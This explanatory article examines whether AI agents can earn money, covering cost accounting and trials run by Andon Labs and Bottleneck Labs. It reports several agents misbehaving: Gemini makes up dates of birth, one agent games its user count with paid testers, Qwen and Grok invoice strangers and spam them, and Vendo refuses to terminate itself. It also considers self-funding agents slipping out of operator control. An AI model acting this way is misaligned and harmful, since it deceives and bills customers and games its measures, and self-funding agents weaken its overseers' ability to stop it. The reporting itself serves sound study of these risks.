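# Can AI Agents Earn Money on Their Own? The Record So Far and the Tests for Economic Autonomy

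## What does it mean for an AI agent to earn money on its own?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, that runs in a loop and uses tools such as a browser, email or a payment card to work toward a goal over many steps. Since 2025, Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, has put agents in charge of vending machines, a shop and a café to find out whether they can run a business. An agent named Mona manages the café, which is in Stockholm. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café logs fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the agent costs at least as much as customers spend, which leaves nothing to cover the milk or the baristas' wages, so the café loses money despite its sales.

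Whether Mona earns money depends on which costs one counts, and on how much of the earning is really Mona's.

### How an agent works, and why it costs money to run

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a web page, pay a supplier or look up what it did yesterday. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and instructions and keeps it running. At each step the harness sends the model its goal, its instructions and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes back a request, such as to email a bakery and order forty rolls. The harness sends the email, adds the result to the record and passes everything to the model again, in a loop that can run for months.

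An agent's results depend on both its model and its harness, and harnesses differ a good deal. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the one behind Andon Labs' businesses as a lead agent with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. A model can read only so much text at once (its context window), and it loses whatever drops out of that window unless the harness has saved it. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a café with a handful of staff. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs, quoted in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), attributes such orders to the context window, because the agent has no trace of old orders once they drop out of it. With a harness that kept better notes, the same model might have bought fewer gloves.

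Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, a chunk of text about as long as a short word. They charge for both what the model reads and what it writes. Colliander (2026) explains in *Ingen vet vad AI kommer kosta*, an article on why companies struggle to budget for AI, that the same question can produce a different answer each time, and so a different bill. Agents make budgeting harder because the harness resends the record at each step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record. After a hundred steps it holds 100,000 tokens, but the model has read 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000 tokens, or about five million in all. Providers often discount repeated text, and harnesses trim old material, so real bills climb less steeply. Still, an agent that watches over a shop all day uses tokens even when no customers come in.

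Tokens are getting cheaper. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, cites data from Ramp, a corporate-card company, in which the effective price firms pay fell 41% between March and September 2026. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, cautions that no single token price captures all activity. Cheaper tokens also don't guarantee smaller bills. Taken at face value, the two figures in the headline of Stan (2026), *AI token prices fell 98% but enterprise bills tripled*, imply that companies were buying about 150 times as many tokens as before. An agent gets cheaper to run if its job stays fixed, but it may not if its operator (the person or company that sets it up, gives it its goal and answers for what it does) keeps giving it more to do.

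### How an agent gets at money

Someone has to give the agent access to a means of payment. The simplest way is for the operator to put payment card details into the harness, so the agent can type them into checkout pages. Andon Labs gave a corporate credit card to Luna, the agent that manages its San Francisco shop, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

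An agent can spend money with a card, but to take money in it needs a payment processor such as Stripe, which collects customers' card payments and passes them on to a bank account. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think up their own businesses and compete for real profit. Each business had a US bank account, a debit card and Stripe payments, along with web hosting, a browser and email, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

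Financial companies now build products that let AI agents handle money. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes a business account from Ant International that agents can use to move money under set permissions. Despite the title, the account belongs to the business. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) calls it a mistake to assume that agents need money of their own. On that view, an agent is like an employee with a company card, who can spend the company's money but doesn't own it.

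A crypto wallet works differently, because anyone who has its secret key can move the coins. Software can hold a key without passing an identity check, so a wallet is the easiest way an agent could control money without a person's name on the account. Even then, a person has often created the wallet and may have kept a copy of the key.

### What counts as profit

Revenue is the money a business receives from customers before subtracting any costs. Full-cost profit is revenue minus every cost, including computing, tools, fees and human help. Seed capital is the money someone gives the agent to start with. It adds to the agent's bank balance, but it is not income.

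Human intervention is any act during a run in which a person makes a decision, supplies an identity, does work or rescues the agent. Identity is the easiest to overlook. Sign-up forms ask for a date of birth, which a program doesn't have, and for consent to legal terms. Faisal reports that in the Make Me a Million test, Google's Gemini 4 Neon twice made up a date of birth. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false one, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms on a business's behalf. An honest agent may therefore need a person to fill in a two-minute form before its business can proceed.

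In this invented example, whether an agent makes a profit depends on which costs are counted. An operator gives the agent $1,000 of seed capital and tells it to sell phone cases online for a month. The agent sells $500 worth of cases, which cost it $300. It also uses $250 of tokens, which the operator pays for on a separate bill. A person puts in five hours, valued at $20 an hour, to pass an identity check, pack parcels and cancel a duplicate order the agent placed.

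| What one subtracts from the $500 of sales | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +$500 |
| Stock ($300) | +$200 |
| Stock and tokens ($550) | −$50 |
| Stock, tokens and five hours of help ($650) | −$150 |

Every line is true, and an enthusiast could report the second in good faith. The business's bank balance would support that report, since it rose from $1,000 to $1,200, but only because the token bill wasn't paid from that account. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation of a vending-machine business, scores models on their bank balance after a year, and what any such score means depends on which bills are paid from the account.

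The loss also depends on prices unrelated to how well the agent traded. If the helper is an engineer at $100 an hour, the loss is $550. If token prices fall by 41%, as in the Ramp data, the token bill drops to $147.50, and the run makes $52.50 before paying for help but loses $47.50 after paying a helper $20 an hour. The token bill would have to fall to $100 for the run to break even with that helper.

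Whether an agent seems to be making money also depends on when its accounts are checked. About a month after the Stockholm café opened, it had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, much of which had gone on one-time setup, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026). Landymore's headline on 12 May was that the agent was "inexorably" driving the café out of business. Three days later, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Calling these results a boom ignores how much of the budget was gone, and calling them ruinous treats setup costs as if they recurred every month. The November figures are more worrying than either headline because tokens are a running cost.

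### Five questions to put to any case

Economic autonomy is the degree to which an agent finds, secures and sustains income through its own decisions while covering its own costs. To judge how autonomous an agent is in a given case, it helps to ask who chose the plan, who did the work, who supplied the capital, who paid the costs, and who keeps the proceeds.

Sources differ on whether Luna came up with the plan to open a store. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* reports that Andon Labs signed a lease in San Francisco and let Luna do what it wanted with the space, and Luna decided to open a store. In Business Insider's account, Luna's mission from the start was to open a physical store. Deciding to open a store is a different achievement from opening one as instructed. An open-ended goal specifies a result and leaves the method to the agent. An earlier Andon Labs agent had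 a goal that sounds open-ended, "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance," but it was running a vending machine in an office, and people had picked the machine and the office.

A clerk at the San Francisco shop told *IEEE Spectrum*, in a passage that Slashdot reproduces, that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna had to be reminded of a policy it had written itself before it moved to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, as Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. People then reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to Pandey (2026) in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. "The AI fired someone" therefore describes a recommendation that people could have turned down. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that the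 company restocked its vending machines at the agent's request and charged a fee. The accounts therefore include the human help as a cost, which they would not if the help were free.

Starting capital lets a business survive its mistakes for a while. Luna started with $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By September the $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to an SFGate account quoted by Slashdot. A human shopkeeper would have had to raise the money and explain the decline to the lender. Luna had to do neither, so the shop's survival to September shows that Andon Labs was patient, not that Luna can earn money on its own.

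Published results are most often incomplete about who paid the costs. The fifteen businesses in the Make Me a Million test together took in $825.91 and lost $2,742, and every one of them lost money. Faisal notes that these losses exclude the cost of computing, for which Andon Labs published no figure.

Any proceeds go to whoever owns the account. For Andon Labs' shop and café, the owner is the company. Lichtenberg reports that Andon Labs also formally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay. In practice, saying that an agent "earned" $500 means that it brought in $500 for its operator.

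### Three claims that people run together

The weakest claim is that an agent can do work worth paying for. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on tasks from its own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Work that falls short of that demanding standard can still be worth paying for, especially if a person checks it. This claim matters most for jobs, because an employer can cut a post as soon as an agent and a part-time checker together cost less than the person who holds it, even if the agent doesn't know how to run a business.

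Running a business at a profit takes more than doing each task competently, since an agent can order stock without trouble but choose the wrong stock. Axel Backlund, who co-founded Andon Labs, says in *When an AI agent opens a new store* that Luna can do separate shopkeeping tasks such as buying stock, setting reasonable prices and finding staff, but that "a strategic element" may be missing. The shop had made $2,000 in sales at that point. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes empty front windows, no signs on the facade, no price tags and many candles.

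If agents learn to run whole businesses at a profit, established companies will face a new kind of competitor. Lukas Petersson, the other co-founder, told Lichtenberg that the danger to them comes from companies with basically no humans. He estimated that full replacement was zero years away for a vending-machine company, two for something like Walmart and five for health care. Petersson builds such systems for a living, and his own shop was still losing money three months after he gave those estimates.

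The remaining claim is that an agent can be self-funding, meaning that its income pays for the computing and services it needs to keep running. This test differs from profit and is in one respect easier, since a self-funding agent need not repay its seed capital or pay for favours. If the token bill in the invented ledger were $150, the $200 left after stock would cover it with $50 to spare, so the agent could keep itself going. The run would still lose $50 at full cost, which includes the five hours of work somebody gave it for free. An agent can also run a profitable shop without being self-funding, if the owner keeps all the money and switches the agent off.

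When asked whether it wanted the café to make a lot of money, Mona replied that "otherwise we cannot survive" (Nextgov/FCW, *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop*, 2026). A language model can produce that sentence regardless of its finances, and the café was still open in November without making a profit.

Self-support matters for safety because an operator can normally stop an agent by no longer paying for it. That doesn't work if the agent pays for its own servers with funds its operator cannot freeze, and such an agent could also buy more computing than anyone meant it to have. Before a conference in June 2026, staff at *Fortune* tested Vendo, an agent that Andon Labs had set up to buy supplies for the event. One of them told Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and it refused. The refusal is weak evidence of anything sinister, because an agent hired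 to buy supplies shouldn't shut down whenever a stranger asks, and Lichtenberg reports that Vendo also turned down a forged letter on hotel stationery. Andon Labs also controlled the system Vendo ran on, so the company could switch it off whether or not it agreed.

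## How does selling subscriptions to AI differ from an AI earning income?

When someone pays an AI company $200 for a month of Claude, the company earns $200. Any money the subscriber then makes with Claude is separate and appears in the subscriber's accounts. Under some other pricing arrangements, the seller's income does depend on what the software achieves.

### Four ways to pay for AI

The simplest arrangement is a flat fee. Claude's individual plans cost $20, $100 or $200 a month depending on how much use they allow, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company. A designer on the $200 plan finds her own clients, decides what to make for them and keeps what they pay. If she finds no clients, Anthropic still keeps her $200. Anthropic's risk is that the computing she uses costs it more than she pays.

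Developers mostly pay by usage, through an application programming interface (API) that lets their software send text to a model and receive its reply. Sonnet 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Anthropic also hosts agents for $0.08 per active hour, or about $58 for a 30-day month of nonstop work, not including tokens. Developers pay these rates whether or not the agent's plan is any good.

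Under payment per result, the seller shares the risk that the agent fails. Suppose a software vendor charges an online shop $1 for each customer query its agent resolves, and each attempt costs the vendor $0.40 in tokens. If the agent resolves 60 of 100 queries, the vendor takes in $60 and spends $40. If it resolves only 30, the vendor loses $10. The shop still finds the customers and decides what refunds the agent may offer. If the contract counts customers who give up as "resolved", the vendor also collects $1 for each of those failures.

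Finally, an agent can sell to customers on its operator's behalf, as Luna does in San Francisco. The agent may choose the stock, set the prices and bring in shoppers, but the operator pays for the agent's mistakes and keeps any profit. In the table, "the customer" is whoever buys the finished product or service, not whoever buys the AI.

| Arrangement | Who finds the customer | Who decides what to do | Who bears the loss | Who keeps the surplus |
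|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Subscriber | Subscriber | Subscriber | Subscriber |
| Metered API | Developer | Developer, who may leave some choices to the software | Developer | Developer |
| Payment per result | The business that hires the vendor | The business sets rules, and the agent decides within them | Vendor, if the agent fails too often | Vendor and business share it |
| Agent selling for its operator | Agent, at least in part | Agent, within the operator's limits | Operator | Operator |

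Some companies charge a subscription and also take a share of what their agents earn. Polsia, a startup whose agents build and run online businesses for its customers, charges about $50 a month and takes 20% of each business's revenue, according to Mixergy's *This AI generates $689K*, an interview with its founder. Polsia also takes 20% of the advertising budget it manages, even when the ads sell nothing, according to TeamDay's *Polsia*, a summary of another interview with him. That fee contradicts the summary's conclusion that Polsia makes money only when the user's business does. Because Polsia takes its share from revenue rather than profit, it can also leave a business with a loss. A business with $1,000 of sales and $900 of other costs would owe Polsia $200 and lose $100. A similar service, Locus Founder, charges a $50 subscription plus 5% of profits above $1,000 a month, according to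 its launch post on the site of the startup investor Y Combinator. It would collect only the subscription from the same business.

### What AI companies' revenues measure

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing described in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Sacra reports that 79% of revenue in the first nine months of the year came from metered use and 21% from subscriptions. Customers owe both charges whether or not they make money.

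Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, estimate that Anthropic and OpenAI together had about $100 billion of annualized revenue in July. Annualized revenue is recent sales scaled up to a full year, so it describes a pace, not money received. Anthropic's actual revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion.

Customers clearly value what they are buying. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. Some of that increase may come from experimentation or fear of falling behind, but customers would be unlikely to increase their spending this much on a useless product.

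People also value many things that earn them nothing, such as recipes and sleep advice. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that personal use makes up around 35% of conversations in Claude's chat app and Cowork, its tool for longer office tasks, on weekdays and just under half on weekends. Business customers matter more to Anthropic's revenue, and many of them presumably profit from Claude. But in interviews at 58 companies for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around the AI. The staff, the managers and the software produce those gains together, and the AI company's sales figures don't show how much each contributed.

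An agent that loses money for its operator can still add to an AI company's revenue. All fifteen businesses in Andon Labs' Make Me a Million test lost money while using tokens. Price cuts can reduce that revenue even when customers get the same work for less. Anthropic estimates that cheaper models and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters.

Anthropic's own financial results don't show whether an AI can earn income either. The company had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. The loss also included about $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Nolan reports that without those charges and stock-based pay, its operating margin was 15%. Selling AI may well be a good business, but people run it. Anthropic decides what to charge, and its sales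 staff close the deals. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that each of them closes more deals now that they work with agents.

### The case that the difference is one of degree

A salesperson on commission earns money even though someone else owns the company and the bank account. If software finds the buyer, makes the sale and brings in a 20% commission, it seems arbitrary to call it just a tool. Payment per result also gives vendors a reason to let agents make more decisions, since every human approval costs the vendor money it can't bill for. An agent that runs all day decides even more for itself, because it picks its next task instead of waiting for a prompt.

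Polsia's founder says in Indie Hackers' *Growing a fully-autonomus business to a $500k/mo in 3 months* that each customer's company has its own loop of marketing, support and operations that runs without human intervention. According to TeamDay, the subscription roughly covers the cost of the AI. If so, most of Polsia's profit must come from its commissions, which depend at least partly on what the agents do.

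This argument is right about decisions, because there is no natural point at which a tool becomes an earner as it goes from drafting a reply to running the support desk. It is weaker on risk, which moves from one company to another and never reaches the agent. If a Polsia agent sells nothing, its customer has wasted the subscription and Polsia gets no commission. Unlike a salesperson who needs sales to pay the rent, the agent has no income or savings to lose. It would bear risk only if it had to pay for its own computing.

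How well the businesses do also matters. In Warner, *This guy says his agent-run company has a $10MM run rate*, Polsia's founder says that about half of customers leave in the first month, many of whom only signed up to look around. Asked why few of the companies seem to be making big money, he replies that Polsia launched only a few months ago and that people should "give it time." The annualized $10 million run rate is evidence that many people want to own a business run by agents. Commission income would be better evidence that the businesses work, because Polsia takes 20% of their revenue, so their total sales are five times the commission.

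### How often people hand over a whole task

Anthropic sorts conversations into automated use, in which a person hands Claude a task with little or no further input, and augmented use, in which the person and Claude work on it together. For November 2025, Anthropic (2026) classed 45% of conversations on Claude.ai as automated and 52% as augmented. The augmented share rose to 53% by February 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Automated use can include follow-up requests, such as asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, which the June report counts as automated.

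How much people delegate depends a lot on the product. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds. In Claude Code, an agent built for programmers, the median session that produced one had a single human prompt. Among sessions that used Sonnet models, those in Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher on a five-point scale of how much Claude decided for itself, so better models don't account for all of the gap.

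People don't seem to hand more of the work over to Claude as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that users who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely to give Claude an instruction and leave it to do the task. Their conversations also succeeded more often, by about four percentage points after controls for the task, model and country. These users may simply be a more skilled group, and Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded. The June report also found that people took about one and a half times as many turns in conversations about better-paid kinds of work as in those about the worst-paid.

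These figures also count tasks rather than businesses. Someone who asks an AI for a blog post with a single prompt has already decided that the post is worth having, and will decide whether to publish it.

Anthropic probably delegates nearly as much work to AI agents as is currently possible. By August 2026, its interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Wilmers and colleagues report that even non-technical employees would need half the work week to read everything their agents wrote. But the agents keep stopping for instructions. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person.

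### One person with many agents

If agents could run most of a business, people working alone should be among the first to benefit, since they have no staff. The best data on their earnings comes from the payments company Stripe, whose Atlas service helps founders set up companies. *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026) reports that, as of the time of writing, solo founders accounted for 63% of the corporations formed through Atlas in the second quarter of 2026. Among solo startups that incorporated in 2025, median revenue in the first six months was 23% lower than for the previous year's group, while top-decile revenue was 19% higher. Top-decile revenue was 61 times the median, up from 34 times four years earlier.

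Everyone in that group can buy the same models for the same price, so the gap between the top and the middle probably comes from something else. The falling median doesn't prove that AI is failing people, because easier tools may lead more people to try a business on a whim. Their tiny revenues would lower the median without making anyone else poorer.

Carey also found that "AI-native" solo startups had almost twice the revenue of others after two years. "AI-native" here means that the product depends on AI models, so a founder who sells a transcription app and makes every decision herself would count. The finding therefore doesn't show that agents can act as entrepreneurs. The revenue figures also leave out the cost of the tokens those products use, which may be high.

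Official statistics are also tricky to use here. *The age of the solopreneur* (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, 2026) explains that until 2022, the US Census Bureau assumed that any business above a certain revenue must have employees and reclassified it accordingly. The older counts therefore left out successful one-person firms, so comparing counts from before and after the change will exaggerate the growth of these firms.

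Interviews show more clearly what the person still does. Huxiu's *AI助力一人公司创业遭遇现实困境* (2026) follows five people in China who started one-person companies with AI. A former software architect in Chengdu paid 150 yuan a month for a GPT subscription, worked nine or ten hours a day, six days a week, and launched two products that nobody used. A product manager in Hangzhou quickly built four products, which nobody used either, and at one point had 986 yuan left. Another founder's impression, from the 50 or 60 such companies he had come across, was that about 20% provided a living and fewer than 10% matched a salary. He thought the few who succeeded would have done so without AI.

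Polsia's founder is far more optimistic, but he divides the work similarly. In TBPN Digest's *Polsia* (2026), he credits AI with about 80% of operations and leaves taste, positioning and audience to people. Positioning means deciding what to sell and to whom, and an audience is a group of possible customers. The Chengdu architect could build products well enough, but he had no one to use them.

### A freelancer hands over her work

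Suppose a freelancer who builds websites bills $5,000 a month and pays $200 a month for an AI subscription. She finds the clients, quotes the prices and works on the sites herself. If she would have billed $4,600 without the AI, then it accounts for $400 of the $5,000, in return for the $200 she pays.

Now suppose she hands the agent one part of the job after another while her billings stay the same. The agent's use exceeds her subscription's limit, so she starts to pay for the extra. She still spends 15 hours checking work for delivery, two hours on pricing and three on finding clients.

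| What the AI does | AI cost | Her hours | Cash left after AI cost | Full-cost profit, with her time at $40 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assists her | $200 | 100 | $4,800 | $800 |
| Delivers the work | $600 | 45 | $4,400 | $2,600 |
| Also sets prices | $650 | 37 | $4,350 | $2,870 |
| Also finds clients | $900 | 20 | $4,100 | $3,300 |

Her cash falls at every step while her full-cost profit rises. She gains only if she can use the 80 hours she gets back. The ratio of her billings to her AI bill falls from 25 when the AI does the least work to less than six when it does the most, so a high ratio is not evidence of autonomy.

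Once the AI delivers the work, it does something clients will pay for, and benchmarks of freelance jobs test this directly. But the freelancer using it still chose the jobs, and the clients hired her. Pricing is the first step where a business decision by the AI can lose her money. If it quotes $400 for a job that should have been priced at $1,000, she is $600 worse off. A fair test of this step is whether the AI turns down work that wouldn't pay.

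Finding clients brings the agent closest to economic autonomy. Companies are already automating parts of this step. According to the March report, sales outreach, such as researching leads and drafting cold emails, at least doubled its share of Anthropic's API traffic in three months. But outreach doesn't always win clients, and her agent may be getting them through a reputation that she spent years building and that the table leaves out. She could test this by having the agent trade under a new name, without access to her past clients, and not checking its work for a few months.

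If the agent passed, the $3,300 surplus might not last. Other freelancers could buy the same agent and cut their monthly charge to $1,700, which would still cover the $900 AI bill and $800 for their time. Most of the surplus would then go to clients through lower prices for websites.

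## What happened when agents were simply told to make money?

Some people have given a model a little money and told it to make more. These models started without the trade, price list and name known to some clients that an agent gets when it takes over a freelancer's work. In the first attempts, in 2023, a person carried out or approved most of the steps. In 2026, two organizations ran trials in which agents could act on their own, with real bank accounts and strangers to sell to. None of the 23 ventures made a profit.

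### The attempts of 2023 and 2024

On March 15, 2023, a day after OpenAI released GPT-4, the designer Jackson Greathouse Fall started a project called HustleGPT. He gave the model a budget of $100 and told it to "turn that into as much money as possible in the shortest time possible." GPT-4 couldn't buy or publish anything itself, so Fall did what it suggested and reported the cash balance back to it. It proposed a website about eco-friendly gadgets that would earn a commission when readers bought through its links. Fall built the site and posted each step on Twitter, where the thread went viral. Within days the venture had more than $1,300 in cash, but most of that came from followers who asked to invest in the popular experiment. The same website might have earned nothing without an audience.

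Two weeks later, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, an agent in today's sense, which ran GPT-4 in a loop with web search and file storage. One of its early sample roles was "Entrepreneur-GPT," whose goal was to increase the user's net worth. By default, the program waited for the user to approve each action. Users could turn off those pauses, but the agent often repeated itself or lost track of its goal while continuing to use tokens. Auto-GPT became famous because so many programmers tried it, rather than for any business it built. It showed that the loop was easy to write, but that GPT-4 was too unreliable to run in it unattended.

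Truth Terminal did get rich on paper. Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher in New Zealand, set up this chatbot with an account on X in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin that summer. In October someone else created a crypto token, Goatseus Maximus, based on a joke religion that the bot had been posting about. People sent some of the tokens to the bot's wallet, and the bot promoted them. Its holdings were soon worth more than $1 million at market prices.

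The $50,000 was a gift, so it counts as seed capital, and the bot did not create the token or buy into it. Ayrey also vetted its posts and managed the wallet. Truth Terminal showed that a model's writing can attract attention and that people will turn that attention into money. But it had no product or customers, and nobody could repeat its success by giving another bot the same instructions.

### One agent, one app and 24 hours

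In July 2026 Bottleneck Labs, a group that tests AI agents, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a day to grow an existing business. The group's *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes the business as a simple iPhone app called GutCheck that was live on Apple's App Store with 61 users. The agent, named Saul, had a Mac mini with administrator rights, an email address, $250 in a bank account, $100 on a virtual payment card and unlimited tokens. Its prompt was "Grow this business as much as possible, now."

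A day later the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and Saul's accounts had fallen from $350 to $250.50. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447. Since $99.50 came out of the accounts, the other $347.50 was presumably the cost of computing. Saul had read 320.7 million tokens, so that would be a little over $1 per million.

Saul started well. It checked the app's cash, users and subscriptions, found parts of the product to improve and made several sound changes to the code. It then decided that finding users was a better use of its time, which seems right for an app that had only 61. But it couldn't post on Reddit or on Product Hunt, a site where people announce new products, and login errors kept it from buying ads from Apple or Meta.

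Saul's best piece of marketing depended on a stranger. Saul emailed Jeffrey Roberts, the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, to ask if it could mention the app on the group's forum, and he said yes within a few hours. A bot check then blocked Saul from the forum, so it asked Roberts to post on its behalf, and he agreed. The $447 doesn't account for the identity and labor that Roberts provided for free.

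Saul also sent many emails to people who had signed up to test early versions of the app. Then it opened an account with TestFi, a service that supplies paid testers, and set up a $99.50 campaign of 50 testers to increase the user count. It configured the campaign to give testers an incentive to pay for the app. Bottleneck Labs calls this reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. Any resulting sale would have counted as revenue, even though Saul had spent its operator's money to get it.

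Saul struggled to pay for the testers. It created a virtual card through the bank's software but couldn't retrieve the security code because that part of the bank's service was broken. Bottleneck Labs admits that it hadn't tested this properly. Saul's session with the other card had expired, and when it logged back in with the wrong email address, it found a wallet with $0 in it. It then tried a direct bank transfer but didn't have the login, and finally emailed TestFi to ask for transfer instructions. Saul's balance fell by exactly the price of the campaign. A better harness would have prevented most of these problems, but it would also have let Saul buy fake users sooner.

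In the last 12 hours of the run, Saul changed the app's price six times. It started with a discounted plan at $4.99 a year, cut the price again within hours and made the app free just before the deadline. Bottleneck Labs writes that the agent "panicked," but the last cut also follows from the prompt, which called for growth and did not mention profit. A free app gets more installs than a paid one. During the run, Chrome also used up all the memory on Saul's computer and froze it for three hours, an eighth of the total time, and there is no sign in the logs that Saul noticed.

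### Seven agents and 2,797 emails

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) describes the next trial, in which seven agents, each running on a different leading model, received the prompt "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Each had 72 hours, a Mac mini, $300 in a bank account, an email address and its own Stripe account, but no existing business. Bottleneck Labs also gave them browsing tools that could get past the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, which removed an obstacle Saul had faced.

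Together the agents took in nothing except $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. They spent about $360 of their $2,100, and their computing cost about another $2,800. They sent 2,797 emails. Their ads appeared 76 times in total, and their websites had 11 genuine visitors.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 came up with a reasonable product, a paid service called CodeProbe that checked public software projects for problems. It made free reports for several projects and emailed them to the owners. When it reached the limit on its email account, it bought a subscription to another email service and sent 113 more messages before that service blocked it. Stripe emails a customer whenever a business issues an invoice, and those emails did not count toward Qwen's limits, so it then sent 50 invoices to people who had not ordered anything. The invoices were for between $49 and $599 each and totaled $12,350.

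In its reasoning logs, Qwen considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive. It concluded that because the recipients had already received a free report, an invoice for a deeper one was "a legitimate sales action." Grok found the same trick after reaching its own email limit and sent invoices totaling $81. When Bottleneck Labs learned what was happening, it stopped both agents and voided every invoice.

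If a few recipients had paid by mistake, Qwen could easily have finished as the most successful agent in the trial. Its Stripe account would have shown several hundred dollars of revenue from software audits. Trials like this therefore need someone to read the logs and contact the customers, because an agent can raise its dollar score by billing people who owe it nothing.

Grok's own business was ApplyBoost, which rewrote résumés. Grok chose résumés because "people pay for that pain point immediately." It collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from threads on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Some of the job seekers wrote back asking it to stop. One started a public thread asking who else was getting spam from ApplyBoost, and said it was arriving about three times a day.

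GPT-5.6 Sol, the model from the July trial, offered to fix a company's landing page within 48 hours. It sent 20 messages, got no replies and then began paying for exposure. Nearly all the agents spent most of their time idle because they had told the harness to wait before calling the model again. Meta's Muse was idle for more than 40 hours in a row.

Qwen also produced the one encouraging result, before the invoices. A programmer agreed to post about CodeProbe in return for a free audit, and wrote that he found it useful. One favorable post in exchange for free work is weak evidence, but it suggests the product was real and the agent could carry out a small, honest deal.

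### Fifteen businesses and twelve sales

Andon Labs' Make Me a Million test gave its agents more money and stricter rules. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 for each, and ran them for 77 hours. According to Faisal, the rules barred agents from making unsolicited contact with strangers. Agents had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. People were not supposed to help them.

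Andon Labs publishes the number of sales and the loss for each business. Revenue plus the loss is roughly what each model spent.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spent, five businesses | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | about $1,711 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | about $1,410 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

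Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, so Astra came first without selling anything. A business that did nothing would have finished on $0, ahead of all fifteen businesses. Astra came close to that, spending an average of $65 per business on advertising. Andon Labs says Astra won by calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. According to *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Andon Labs also thought Astra reached this conclusion more out of pessimism than from data.

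The pessimism was justified over those 77 hours. Fable sold far more than Astra but lost more than twice as much. An owner who planned to stay in business might still prefer Fable's results, because its losses came with some information about what people would pay for. Faisal reports that Astra also read the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it rejected paying customers.

Astra filed 21 requests for human help. Neon did several things itself that the other two models passed to a person, which made it the most independent of the three. But it also made up the birth dates mentioned earlier and promised customers things it didn't yet have. A ranking based only on requests for help would therefore place an agent that makes up information above one that asks for it. Faisal describes both a ban on human help and tasks that agents sent to a human, so the runs may not have been completely free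 of intervention.

Three of Fable's businesses spent more on each sale than they took in. Same Day Funeral Programs took in $338 from two orders, the most of any business in the test, but also made the biggest loss, $503. It must have spent about $841, or $420 per order, while each order brought in an average of $169. Rescheck Desk, which prepared energy-code reports that builders need for permits, sold four at an average of $79 and spent about $112 on each sale. Santa Picked Up also made four sales, but it spent at least $44 on each and took in no more than $11.

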